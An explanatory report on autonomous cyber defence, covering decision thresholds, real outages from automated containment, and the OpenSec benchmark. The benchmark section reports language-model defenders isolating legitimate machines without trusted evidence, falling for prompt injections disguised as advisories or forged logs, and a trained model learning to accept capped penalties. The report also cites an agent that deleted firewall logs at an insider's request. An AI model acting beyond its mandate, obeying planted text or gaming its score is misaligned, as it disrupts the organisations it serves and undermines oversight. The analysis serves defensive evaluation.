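# Guardrails and secure-by-design practice for autonomous cyber defence systems

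## What autonomous cyber defence systems do

An autonomous cyber defence system is software that detects attacks on a computer network and responds to them without a person approving each response. It might cut a laptop off the network, block an internet domain or cancel an employee's login. Antivirus programs, a simple form, have quarantined suspicious files for decades. Newer systems can take more kinds of action and choose among them in more elaborate ways. The most elaborate use language models to read an alert, search the surrounding logs and order a response.

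Autonomous cyber defence has no generally accepted definition. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, surveyed the field in 2023 with Britain's Alan Turing Institute and described agents that take over some of human defenders' tasks but work at the speed of the attack. Those defenders usually belong to a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems and respond to attacks. An autonomous system does part of the SOC's work, and most of the disagreement is about how much it should do.

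### One intrusion, from stolen password to stolen data

In a hypothetical but typical intrusion, a clerk in an accounts department types her password into a fake login page. The next morning, an attacker signs in as her from a rented server abroad. The defender's telemetry (the logs, alerts and network records a defence system uses to judge what is happening) now contains one successful login from an unfamiliar country and device. This is weak evidence of an attack, since the clerk may be travelling.

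A person or program has to decide whether the login deserves attention, which SOC staff call triage. According to Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds*, threat hunters at the security company CrowdStrike start from more than 14 million detection leads a day and end with about 36,000 customer notifications a year, roughly one for every 140,000 leads. No team can read all of those leads by hand, so software already discards most of them. If the clerk's login still looks suspicious after triage, the defender can end her session and ask her to log in again with a second proof of identity, which delays her by a minute if the suspicion is wrong.

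If nobody acts, the attacker reaches the clerk's workstation, lists the other machines on the network and finds an administrator's credentials that a support technician left behind. The telemetry now shows administrative tools running on a machine whose owner has never used them. At this point the defender can isolate the workstation so that it communicates only with the security console. Isolation is a typical form of containment, which is any action that limits an attack.

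The attacker uses the administrator's login to move to a file server, a step called lateral movement. An administrator's account connecting from a clerk's computer is strong evidence of an attack, but containment now means disabling that account and perhaps isolating a server that a whole department depends on. Finally, the attacker compresses the customer files and uploads them to a domain the company has never contacted. Blocking the domain stops the rest of the transfer but cannot retrieve the files already sent. To recover, the defenders remove whatever the attacker left behind, rebuild the affected machines from clean copies, reset passwords and lift the containment once it is safe.

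As the attack progresses, the evidence improves but the useful responses become more disruptive. A system that contains the attack early causes little disruption, but it is acting on a guess. If it waits for good evidence, containment is very disruptive and may save little.

### How the software chooses an action

The oldest method is the fixed rule, which pairs a condition with an action. For example, if one account logs in from two distant countries within an hour, the rule might end its sessions. A playbook extends this into a written sequence of response steps that a person or a machine can carry out. SOCs use both every day. An auditor can read a rule before it runs and work out what it will do with a given input. However, Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, note that static rules struggle when workloads shift and attackers change their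 methods.

In reinforcement learning, a software agent learns how to respond to attacks through practice instead of following written rules. Researchers build a simulated network, called a gym, in which the agent observes the state of the machines, picks an action from a fixed list and receives a numerical reward. Over many simulated attacks, the agent adjusts its choices to increase its total reward. As an illustration, a designer might subtract ten points at every step for each machine the attacker holds and one point for each healthy machine the agent has taken offline. Raising the penalty for taking healthy machines offline makes the trained agent less likely to isolate any machine. However, the agent's policy is encoded in many numerical parameters, which an auditor cannot read like a playbook.

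Such agents remain largely a research subject in late 2026. CSET found their abilities "rudimentary and incomplete" compared with the complexity of real networks and expected operational use to be years away. The agents and simulated training environments (gyms) then available handled fewer variables than the systems that play Go or Atari games, and an agent trained in a simulated network also has to work in a real network that differs from it. That assessment is three years old, but the commercial tools released since then rely mainly on language models.

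A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads an alert, plans a next step, calls a tool such as a log search, reads the result and plans again, with some memory of what it has already found. In their survey, Lazer and colleagues contrast this with classical monitoring, which checks fixed data streams against fixed thresholds. An agent that sees the clerk's odd login can then examine her workstation, the processes on it and the other accounts that have accessed it. Lazer and colleagues grade autonomy from level 0, a single fixed response to a request, to level 4, continuous planning and learning, and they rate level 4 as very high risk and hard to audit.

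Products of this type are on the market, including Microsoft Security Copilot, Exabeam Copilot and Cymulate AI Copilot, which the survey lists as tools that support phishing triage, threat intelligence analysis and incident response. Governments are experimenting too. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a 2026 UK government case study, describes tests of frontier models in the government's own cyber defence. The tests come under a centre run jointly by the science and technology ministry and the National Cyber Security Centre. Supporting an analyst is much easier than containing an attack alone, and there is much less evidence of language models containing attacks alone on live networks.

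Real products mix these methods. A language model may do the triage while a fixed playbook carries out the containment, or a model may write the rules. Lazer and colleagues describe Argos, a research system that generates human-readable rules for spotting anomalies. The label "AI-powered" covers all of these arrangements, so a buyer needs to know which component decides on each action.

### People in the loop, and two ways to be wrong

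Engineers describe the human role by its position relative to the loop of detection and response. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. For example, the system proposes isolating a workstation and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, the system isolates the workstation while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone approving or monitoring the action. One product can use all three arrangements, for instance by ending suspicious sessions on its own but requiring approval before it acts on a server.

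Any of these arrangements can produce two kinds of error. False containment means containing something legitimate, such as the workstation of a clerk who really was travelling. A missed attack is an intrusion that the system fails to recognise or act on. A system that is more cautious about acting makes fewer false containments but misses more attacks. Let p be the probability that the suspicious activity is an attack, F the loss from false containment and M the loss from leaving a real attack alone. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F and waiting has an expected loss of p × M, so acting has the lower expected loss whenever p exceeds F / (F + M).

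As an illustration, if isolating a laptop by mistake does 1 unit of harm and missing an attack does 50, isolation is justified once the probability of an attack, p, exceeds about 2%. If the machine is a payment server and mistaken isolation also does 50 units of harm, the threshold rises to 50%. The same evidence can therefore justify isolating the laptop but not the server. The formula assumes that containment works and that all three quantities are known. In practice, the harm values are guesses, and p often comes from the same software whose reliability is in doubt.

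A product is secure by design if its maker builds security into the whole of it from the start instead of leaving the work to the customer. It is secure by default if it is safe as delivered, without the customer changing its settings. A defence system that can restrict its own powers to a short list of machines has part of a secure design, but it is not secure by default if its maker ships it with that restriction switched off and with administrator rights over the entire network.

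### The case for acting without review

The argument for dispensing with human review rests on how little time defenders have. The usual measure is breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access and lateral movement to another system. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest took 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) cites an intrusion from the same report in which the attacker began extracting data within four minutes of entry. An analyst who opens an alert after ten minutes and studies it for twenty will finish after the average intruder has reached a second machine, and no human could approve a response in time to stop the fastest.

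Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to others, who steal data or deploy ransomware. According to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on investigations by Google's incident-response business Mandiant, the median time before that hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This figure needs careful interpretation because much of the drop comes from a change of method. The first group now often plants the second group's malware during the original infection, which leaves almost no delay before the hand-off. The pattern is also uncommon, appearing in 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

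Many intruders move slowly. Mandiant reports that the median time an intruder stays undetected rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of long-term espionage and North Korean IT worker operations. Patient intruders often hide in devices at the network's edge that produce little standard telemetry, and faster response does not help against an attack that no sensor records. The speed figures therefore strongly support quick containment for one large class of intrusion, criminal attacks that move within minutes and leave traces. These figures come from companies that sell defence, and they measure how fast attackers move, not how often an automatic response would hit the right machine.

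They also describe 2025, and AI has advanced since. In December 2026 the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". However, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates over the summer, but that attacks had not yet risen comparably.

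### Why defenders cannot simply copy attackers

The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, a September 2026 post by Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot use AI agents at full speed, even if attackers do. Chismon starts from a maxim he credits to the security researcher Halvar Flake, that the problems of offence are all technical and those of defence are all "political". An attacker's questions, such as whether an exploit exists for a given weakness or how to avoid detection, have answers that a machine can check. As Martin relays the argument, the exploit works or it does not, and the malware "calls home" or stays silent. Automated tools do well with such signals, but defence often has no clear state of success to report.

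Failure also has different consequences for attackers and defenders. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a defensive action takes place on the live systems it is supposed to protect, so a bad patch can take down the staff's remote access and a bad firewall rule can stop a business function. Chismon remarks that, to some board members, an IT outage caused by a botched defence would look much like one caused by an attacker.

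"Political" here means related to running an organisation. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, a consultant's commentary on the post, lists the NCSC's examples: getting the budget to replace an old server, scheduling downtime for patching, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it will break. The intrusion is the attacker's whole job, but the organisation has to weigh defence, "a cost of doing business", against its other costs, and a better model removes none of these obstacles.

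The lack of signals is easier to address than the question of responsibility. After a patch, a tester can rerun the old exploit to see whether it still works. Containment is harder to score, because silence after an isolation may mean that the intruder has left or has moved somewhere without sensors. Even a far more accurate model would not remove the need for human responsibility, since the people who run a business have to decide which outages it will risk. Chismon concludes that a human must weigh each action and answer for it, but people can answer for actions they have not weighed individually. For example, a board could agree in advance that the system may take any clerk's laptop offline for an hour, and answer for that decision. Whether that is acceptable depends on how far the damage can spread and how easily someone can undo it, and the post offers a framework for judging such risks.

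According to Martin, Chismon considers safe autonomous action an unsolved problem and thinks agentic defence is not ready for anyone to rely on. Chismon advises organisations to start with low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts, and to keep improving their security "the traditional way" in the meantime.

### Cyber Shield

The NCSC and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology are planning Cyber Shield, which would use paired AI agents across government networks and critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* describes "red" agents that would probe systems for weaknesses and "blue" agents that would defend them in real time, within limits set by the systems' owners, government bodies or regulators.

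*NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* (Muncaster, 2026) lists six functions that the NCSC says it needs. Two resemble familiar automation: scanning British internet addresses for exposed weaknesses and blocking known malicious domains nationwide. The other four are AI that is reliable and explainable enough for live systems, agents that cooperate securely while each organisation keeps control of its own, autonomous discovery and mitigation of vulnerabilities, and real-time information sharing to detect and contain intruders.

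Little of this exists yet. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that automated scanning exists in some form, but fully autonomous fixing of vulnerabilities does not. It adds that the NCSC gave no timeline for its July 2026 plan. In May, The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026) had reported a hope that the system would be running within five years. In late November, Galbraith (2026), in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, still treated execution as the main uncertainty.

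Practitioners who spoke to Computer Weekly welcomed the aim but doubted that it could be achieved, for reasons close to Chismon's. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio pointed to old infrastructure and slow patching, which would keep defence well below machine speed however capable the agents were. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked who would act on the findings of a national vulnerability scanner. Michael Jepson, who runs penetration tests at CybaVerse, commonly finds weak passwords, badly enforced multi-factor authentication and organisations with poor visibility of their own systems. In his experience, many breaches come from process or configuration failures that an AI agent would not flag.

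## What goes wrong when automated defences act without review

### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are rare among the events that a defence system examines, so even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's system examines 10,000 events a day, 10 of which are real attacks. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events will flag an average of 9.9 attacks and 99.9 harmless events a day, so only about 9% of its alarms will be correct.

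By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are correct is d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)), where b is the base rate (the share of alerts that come from attacks), d is the share of attacks that the detector flags and f is the share of harmless alerts that it flags. Raising d to 100% increases the share of correct alarms only from 9.0% to 9.1%. The false-alarm rate f has far more influence because it applies to 9,990 alerts instead of 10. For 95% of alarms to be correct, there can be only about 0.52 false alarms a day alongside the 9.9 true ones, so f must be about 0.005%, or one false alarm for every 19,000 harmless alerts.

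If analysts review the alarms, the hundred false ones take up their time, but a system that acts on every alarm isolates or blocks a hundred legitimate laptops, accounts or domains every day. A 9% chance of an attack may justify isolating one laptop if a missed attack would do fifty times as much harm as an unnecessary isolation, but a hundred isolations a day would themselves be an outage.

Attacks can be much rarer than one in a thousand alerts. CrowdStrike's ratio of customer notifications to leads is one to 140,000. If attacks were that rare among alerts, the detector in the example would be right about once in 1,400 alarms. SOCs therefore run several checks in sequence. If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, false alarms would fall from a hundred a day to one. About 91% of the remaining alarms would be correct, but one more attack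 would be missed every ten days. In practice the mistakes are related, because two checks that read the same telemetry will both tend to misjudge an administrator who does something legitimate but unusual at midnight.

### OpenSec: language models with containment tools

An agent adds checks of this kind when it investigates before acting. OpenSec, a simulated exercise released in January 2026, measures whether language models do this when they have the power to contain an attack. Its developer describes it in *Frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026). Each episode is one intrusion, which starts with a phishing email and moves through stolen credentials, lateral movement and access to data to attempted data theft. One language model plays the attacker, and fixed rules limit its moves so that the attack follows these stages in order. The model under test plays the defender and has 15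 steps, and the attack continues while it investigates. In each step it can search the logs, open an email or alert, isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account. It finishes by submitting a report.

A program then compares the model's actions with the known facts of the scenario. It gives no credit for a report that recommends isolating a machine if the model never isolated it. Each piece of evidence also has a trust label (untrusted, corroborated or verified), so the program can check whether the model had fetched trusted evidence about a target before acting against it.

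The January study tested four models in 40 episodes each: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek v3.2. The models contained something in 62.5% to 100% of episodes and contained something legitimate in 45% to 82.5%. Only 37.5% to 54.2% of their containment actions followed trusted evidence about the target. In February the developer published results for four more models, shown in the lower half of the table. The fourth column, calculated from the two before it, shows how often a model contained something legitimate in the episodes where it contained anything.

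| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong containment, among episodes with any | Actions preceded by trusted evidence | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65.0% | 70.3% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 57.5% | 76.7% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 72.0% | 39.2% | 10.6 |
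| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60.0% | 61.5% | 35.2% | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 62.6% | 7.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 72.2% | 9.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45.0% | 85.7% | 26.7% | 10.6 |

These rates count episodes with at least one wrong containment, so they are higher than the share of actions that were wrong. GPT-5.2 erred in 82.5% of episodes but took 0.45 wrong containment actions for every correct one, so about 31% of its containment actions were wrong. OpenSec calls the ratio of wrong to correct containment actions "blast radius", a term that elsewhere means how many systems and users one wrong or compromised action can affect. These figures are not enough to support the developer's remark that an agent with GPT-5.2's error rate "creates more incidents than it resolves".

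Whenever a model acted, the real threat was among its targets. OpenSec's developer concludes that the models can detect attacks but lack restraint, because they also act against targets outside the attack. GPT-5.2 tended to wrongly isolate the machine that attackers in these scenarios reach next, and to block harmless domains such as a billing site and a personnel portal. All eight models began in nearly the same way in every scenario, with a log search, an alert and an email. The developer attributes these patterns to the models applying routines from their training data instead of relying on the evidence. This explanation fits the results, but OpenSec did not test it, and some human responders would also isolate a machine that an intruder is about to reach.

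Every scenario also contained a prompt injection, which is text placed in a language model's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. OpenSec counted a violation when the defender called a tool with content from the planted text, for example to block a domain that appeared nowhere else. Crude commands to ignore previous instructions had violation rates of only 0% to 7.5% across the eight models. Text disguised as ordinary SOC material, such as a fake security advisory or a forged log entry, had much higher rates of 15% to 25% for the January models, 42.5% for Sonnet 4.6 and 45% for Opus 4.6. Injections that used several steps or languages never succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 but reached a rate of 15% against Opus 4.6. An attacker who can steer a defender this way may not need to break the production system, because the defender can take it offline.

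### How well the OpenSec finding holds up

Each model's rate of wrong containment is uncertain because it was measured over only 40 episodes. Sonnet 4.5 made a wrong containment in 18 of 40 (95% Wilson confidence interval 31% to 60%) and GPT-5.2 in 33 of 40 (68% to 91%). The difference between these two models is probably real, but Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could easily have the same true rate. The true uncertainty may be larger because the number of distinct scenarios is unclear. The developer reports 20 evaluation scenarios for each difficulty level in one place and 40 per model, all at standard difficulty, in another. If each model met the same 20 scenarios twice and the repeats added no information, Sonnet 4.5's interval would widen to 26% to 66%.

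Sonnet 4.5 looks restrained mostly because it contained nothing in 15 episodes. It made a wrong containment in 18 of the 25 episodes where it acted (72%), a rate similar to DeepSeek v3.2's. Longer investigation was not associated with more accurate containment. GPT-5.2 Codex acted almost as early as GPT-5.2 and had the lowest error rate of the eight models once it acted, although with so few episodes this could be chance. Sonnet 4.6 most often had trusted evidence before acting (72% of its actions), but it still contained something legitimate in 37 of 40 episodes.

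Part of this comes from the evidence measure itself, which records whether a model had read trustworthy evidence about a machine, but not whether that evidence pointed to a compromise. In the base-rate formula, these models have both a high d and a high f, and f matters most when attacks are rare. An agent that cannot tell a compromised machine from a healthy one has a problem with detection as well as restraint.

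Some of the test conditions may have encouraged action. The prompt listed every containment tool, and every episode contained a real attack, so a model was never wrong to assume one. The results therefore do not show how the models would treat a false alarm, and most alarms are false. According to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the project's leaderboard, the developer capped each reply at 600 tokens (fragments of words) and left reasoning at its default, which meant that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did no step-by-step reasoning before answering. Either model might do better with reasoning switched on. Kimi K2.5, which did reason, acted in the fewest episodes but erred in 86% of the episodes in which it acted. No human analysts took the test, so there is no baseline for how many mistakes a competent person would make in 15 steps.

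The scoring did not penalise failing to contain an attack. A correct containment earned one point and a wrong one lost half a point, with losses capped at one point for each type of action. The eight models had not trained on this score, so it cannot explain why they acted rashly, and the percentages in the table do not depend on it. However, a ranking by total score is hard to interpret, because an agent that does nothing loses no points for the theft that follows.

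The score also worked badly as a training signal. When the developer used it to train a small open model, Qwen3-4B, the trained model acted in 75% of episodes and made a wrong containment in 70%. After two wrong isolations, a third added almost nothing to the penalty. The developer concludes that the model learned to act more often and accept the capped penalties.

Detection is also easier in OpenSec than on a live network, because the defender starts with an alert and the attack always takes the same general form. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (2026) tested five models at threat hunting, the open-ended search through records for signs of an intruder. None passed, with the best model meeting the required standard on 5 of 13 attack tactics and the other four on none. "Restraint, not detection" therefore describes the models' weakness in one narrow but common type of incident, where something has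 already pointed to the attack.

Newer models have since superseded all eight in the table, and their error rates may be different. Newer models are not necessarily more restrained, since the share of episodes with a wrong containment rose from 45% with Sonnet 4.5 to 92.5% with Sonnet 4.6. The developer had tentatively linked Sonnet 4.5's caution to the safety-first principles Anthropic publishes for its models, but the two newer Anthropic models in the table had the highest rates of all eight.

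### Damage from real automated systems

Most evidence from live systems comes from automation simpler than language-model agents. No such agent appears in the public accounts of the outages below, so they show what damage mistaken containment can do, but not how often an agent would cause it. There are four kinds of damage: lost service, locked-out responders, harm to third parties and destroyed evidence.

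The most common failure is lost service. On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update that caused its software to misidentify svchost.exe, a file Windows XP needs to run, as a virus and quarantine it. Computers in hospitals, universities and companies restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. McAfee could not send a corrected update to disconnected machines, so administrators had to repair many of them by hand.

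Microsoft Defender made a similar mistake in 2026 with DigiCert certificates, which computers use to verify websites and software. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Flags DigiCert Certificates as Malware*, reports that a faulty update caused Defender to flag the certificates as malware and, in some cases, remove them from Windows systems. According to *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert root certificates as malware*, the removal was part of Defender's standard response to malware, and a corrected update restored the certificates.

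The best-documented recent case happened at Railway, a company that hosts other firms' applications and databases. On 11 February 2026, its engineers added rules to an automated system that shuts down abusive programs. *Incident Report* (Over, 2026) describes what followed almost minute by minute. At 12:35 UTC, Railway tested the rules in a dry run, a form of shadow mode, in which the system works on live data and records what it would do but changes nothing. The rules appeared to identify abuse accurately. At 14:33, the engineers began enabling them, and the system shut down legitimate programs too, including customers' databases. Staff noticed at 14:47 and withdrew the change at 14:56, but recovery took until 18:31.

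About 3% of the services on the platform went down. The automated defence acted wrongly for 23 minutes, and repairs took another three and a half hours. During the repairs, the dashboard still showed some of the stopped programs as running. Customers who tried to restart their own services added to the load and slowed the recovery.

Railway had taken the usual precautions. It had tested the rules on a separate copy of the system, done the dry run and then released the change in stages. However, the live release came less than two hours after the dry run. Over writes that engineers noticed the fault after the rollout was complete. If so, the staged release was complete within 14 minutes, which left almost no time to learn from the early stages. Railway has since promised longer observation periods, tests against a wider range of common programs and safeguards for types of program it knows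 are legitimate.

Containment can also lock out the people who have to repair the damage. In April 2025, Microsoft's Entra ID, which manages staff logins for many organisations, wrongly treated accounts as compromised and blocked them. Some administrators said the affected accounts included ones whose passwords had not been used anywhere else, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*. Many blamed a new feature, MACE Credential Revocation, which looks for leaked passwords. According to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts*, Microsoft attributed the problem to internal errors in logging tokens, the digital passes that keep a user signed in.

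In Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), an administrator describes having an account blocked by a feature called MACE Credential Revocation. An internal Microsoft process had added the feature to the organisation's directory at five o'clock that Saturday morning, and the administrator had never come across it before. If an automatic block like this affects every administrator at once, nobody inside the organisation can lift it.

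Automated defences can harm third parties who did not choose them or even know about them. The Welchia worm of 2003 is an extreme example. It entered Windows computers through the same flaw as Blaster, a destructive worm then spreading across the internet. Without the owners' consent, it deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the machines. Whatever its author intended, Welchia flooded networks with traffic as it searched for more computers, disrupting the organisations whose computers it was patching.

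In May 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud suspended Railway's own account. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes an outage of about eight hours. Google restored access to the account 19 minutes after Railway's monitoring first raised the alarm, but disks, machines and networking each had to be recovered separately. Programs on servers that Railway owned or rented from Amazon kept running but became unreachable, because the software that directed traffic to them ran on Google's cloud. An automatic protection at GitHub, a site that stores software code, then limited Railway's requests after a burst of retries, which temporarily stopped some users from logging in.

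Some of Railway's 3 million users could not retrieve their own database backups during the outage, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026). Khanduri and De Arkland call the suspension incorrect and say that Google contacted no individual customers beforehand, but TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reports that Google had seen a surge of abuse across many accounts, mainly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users. InfoQ found no public explanation from Google, so most of the detail comes from Railway. Google's automation made a similar but smaller mistake in August, when it wrongly marked hundreds of Blogger sites as malicious, according to TechRadar's *Google Blogger locks out thousands of users after malware false positive*.

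Unlike the other harms, loss of evidence can occur even when the system is right about the attack. Some malware exists only in a computer's working memory. Shutting the machine down erases that malware, along with records of open connections and running commands that could show investigators where else the intruder went. Rebuilding the machine from a clean copy also erases the evidence on its disk. If the intruder notices the containment, they may delete traces on machines that the system has missed. The outages at Railway and Microsoft offer little evidence about this risk, because the affected machines and accounts had no intruder to investigate. Isolating a machine from the network while leaving it switched on limits the attack and preserves the contents of its memory.

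### The damage that waiting does

Anyone arguing for caution has to count the attacks that continue while a system investigates. In all 15 OpenSec episodes where Sonnet 4.5 contained nothing, it investigated for 11 to 15 steps and submitted a report, and the attacker reached the data theft stage. A company that bought this model for its low rate of wrong containments would have had files stolen in these attacks.

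Waiting may do even more harm where computers control physical equipment. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, give the example of an electricity substation under attack. A defence system may have to isolate the substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading through the grid, but regulatory procedures take minutes or longer. They call this mismatch the "governance latency gap" and argue that people must exercise their authority in advance, through the system's design, because nobody can approve the action when it happens.

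The argument is sound where the deadline really is milliseconds, but it supports less autonomy than it first appears to. The substation is a stylised scenario, not a measured incident. Yazdinejad and colleagues note that current grid systems would normally confine automatic responses to the network, and would forbid changes to safety-critical equipment without human authorisation. A language model that takes seconds to read an alert is too slow for a millisecond deadline, whereas a fixed rule can meet it and engineers can examine the rule before they install it. A fast response can still harm others, since isolating a substation or rerouting its traffic may disrupt neighbouring systems, sometimes across a border.

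In an office network there is usually more time. A log search often takes seconds, so an agent could run several more before isolating a server and still act well within the 29-minute average breakout time reported by CrowdStrike. OpenSec does not measure how much delay these checks would add, because its 15 steps do not correspond to minutes. If an intruder needs only 27 seconds, there may be no time for further searches, and the organisation would need to decide beforehand what the system may do on weak evidence.

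## Deciding which actions the system may take alone

Before an attack starts, an organisation has to decide which actions its defence system may take alone, because an intruder who moves within minutes leaves no time to decide during the attack. One answer rarely suits the whole system, so the organisation has to decide for each action separately.

### Listing and rating the actions

The list should start from the permissions that the system's accounts hold, since these determine what it can do, whatever its manual describes. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a May 2026 paper by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives a hypothetical example. A company lets an update agent write to the whole file system so that it can install patches. An insider asks the agent to apply a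 patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it installs the patch and deletes the logs. The company had not meant the agent to delete logs, but a list based on its permissions would have included that action.

Each action then needs three ratings. Reversibility is how quickly and completely staff can undo the action and its consequences. For example, they can reconnect a payment server within minutes, but they cannot recover the sales lost while it was disconnected. Blast radius is how many systems and users one wrong action can affect. Effect on others is how much the action can affect customers, suppliers and other people outside the organisation.

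Official frameworks use similar ratings. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. According to Martin, Chismon's post for the NCSC uses reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Predictability depends partly on which component orders the action. A fixed rule that isolates a laptop under a written condition is easier to predict than a language model that decides case by case. An organisation could therefore let the rule isolate laptops without approval but require approval when the model proposes it.

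The ratings help place each action in one of four classes: "alone", "alone with later review", "after approval" and "never". Later review means a person checks every use of the action soon afterwards and can reverse it. The assignments below are illustrative, and another organisation could reasonably choose differently.

| Action | Reversibility | Blast radius | Effect on others | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
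| End one user's session | Full, at the next login | One user | None | Alone |
| Isolate one laptop | Full, within minutes | One user | Little | Alone |
| Block a web domain for all staff | Within minutes, but some messages may be lost | All staff | The domain's owner may lose business | Alone with later review |
| Isolate a payment server | Within minutes, but not the lost sales | All customers | Customers cannot pay | After approval |
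| Revoke every login | Over hours or days | Whole organisation | Customers and partners lose service | After approval |
| Rebuild a machine from a clean copy | None for the evidence on its disk | One machine | Little | After approval |
| Delete files on an attacker's server | None | Unknown | The server may belong to another victim | Never |

People have to make these assignments. Under the joint guidance, designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs approval. If the agent decided, an attacker who could mislead it about the evidence could also mislead it about whether it needs approval. Any action missing from the list should count as "never" until someone has rated it.

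### How sure the system must be

Even for an action in the "alone" class, the organisation has to decide how strong the evidence must be. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, D the damage an attacker would do while the system waited for a reviewer, and C the cost of false containment. If the system acts at once, it loses C whenever the threat is not real, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C. If it waits, it loses D whenever the threat is real, so its expected loss is p × D. Acting before review is better when

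p × D > (1 − p) × C.

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + D) > C, so the system should act first when p exceeds C / (C + D). The comparison leaves out the disruption from containing a real attack, because a competent reviewer would order the same containment a little later.

D is usually smaller than the loss from not responding to an attack at all, and it shrinks as review gets faster. The table shows three illustrative cases, with costs in any currency. The last column assumes that damage grows in proportion to time and that review takes a fifth as long.

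| Action | C | D | Threshold | Threshold with faster review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | 200 | 20,000 | about 1% | about 5% |
| Isolate a payment server | 50,000 | 200,000 | 20% | about 56% |
| Revoke every login | 2 million | 3 million | 40% | about 77% |

A detector whose alarms are right 9% of the time, as in the base-rate example, could therefore isolate laptops before review but not the payment server. An organisation with analysts on duty all night has less reason to let the system act alone than one whose analysts go home at six. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a survey by CSET and the Alan Turing Institute, recommends concentrating on areas where autonomy helps most, which the same logic supports. It notes that some situations do not need autonomous agents, such as those where speed is not the limiting factor. In those situations, D is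 close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%.

The derivation assumes that containment stops all further damage. If the intruder has probably moved on, isolating the payment server might prevent only half of D. The benefit of acting then falls to 100,000, and the threshold rises from 20% to 33%.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule depends on p being well calibrated, meaning that among the alerts the system rates at 20%, about one in five proves to be a real attack. Suppose a system reports 50% for a group of alerts of which only 20% are real. Isolating a laptop is still right, because acting has an expected loss of 160 and waiting 4,000. But revoking every login is a serious mistake, with an expected loss of 1.6 million against 600,000 for waiting, even though the reported 50% is above the threshold. Large errors in p are therefore acceptable for actions with a very low threshold,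 but not for those with a high one.

Calibration is also hardest to check for the most disruptive actions, because the events that would justify them are rare. An organisation may see hundreds of suspicious laptops a year but few or no attacks that call for revoking every login. If 10 of 25 past cases (40%) were real, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about 20% to 60%. Exercise results are a poor substitute for real cases. About 69% of GPT-5.2's containment actions in OpenSec were correct, which is above all three thresholds, but every OpenSec episode contained a real attack.

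The rule also treats each decision separately. If errors are independent, wrongly isolating a few laptops has a small, predictable cost. But a faulty update can make the system wrong about every laptop at once, as McAfee's did in 2010, and the loss is then far more than 200 per machine because the company cannot work. A cap on the number of actions limits the loss. If the system may isolate at most 20 laptops an hour without approval, its mistakes cost at most 4,000 an hour in the example. The cap would also slow the response to a real worm, so reaching it should alert a person, who can then decide about the whole group.

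Averages handle irreversible losses poorly. A company might survive a loss of 2 million but not one of 20 million, and no later saving compensates for a patient harmed when a hospital system goes offline. One remedy is to limit C as well as p, so that above a certain worst-case cost the system needs human approval however confident it is. Irreversibility can also favour acting, since staff can reconnect an isolated laptop but cannot retrieve stolen files. The case for acting alone is therefore strongest when a reversible containment measure might prevent an irreversible loss.

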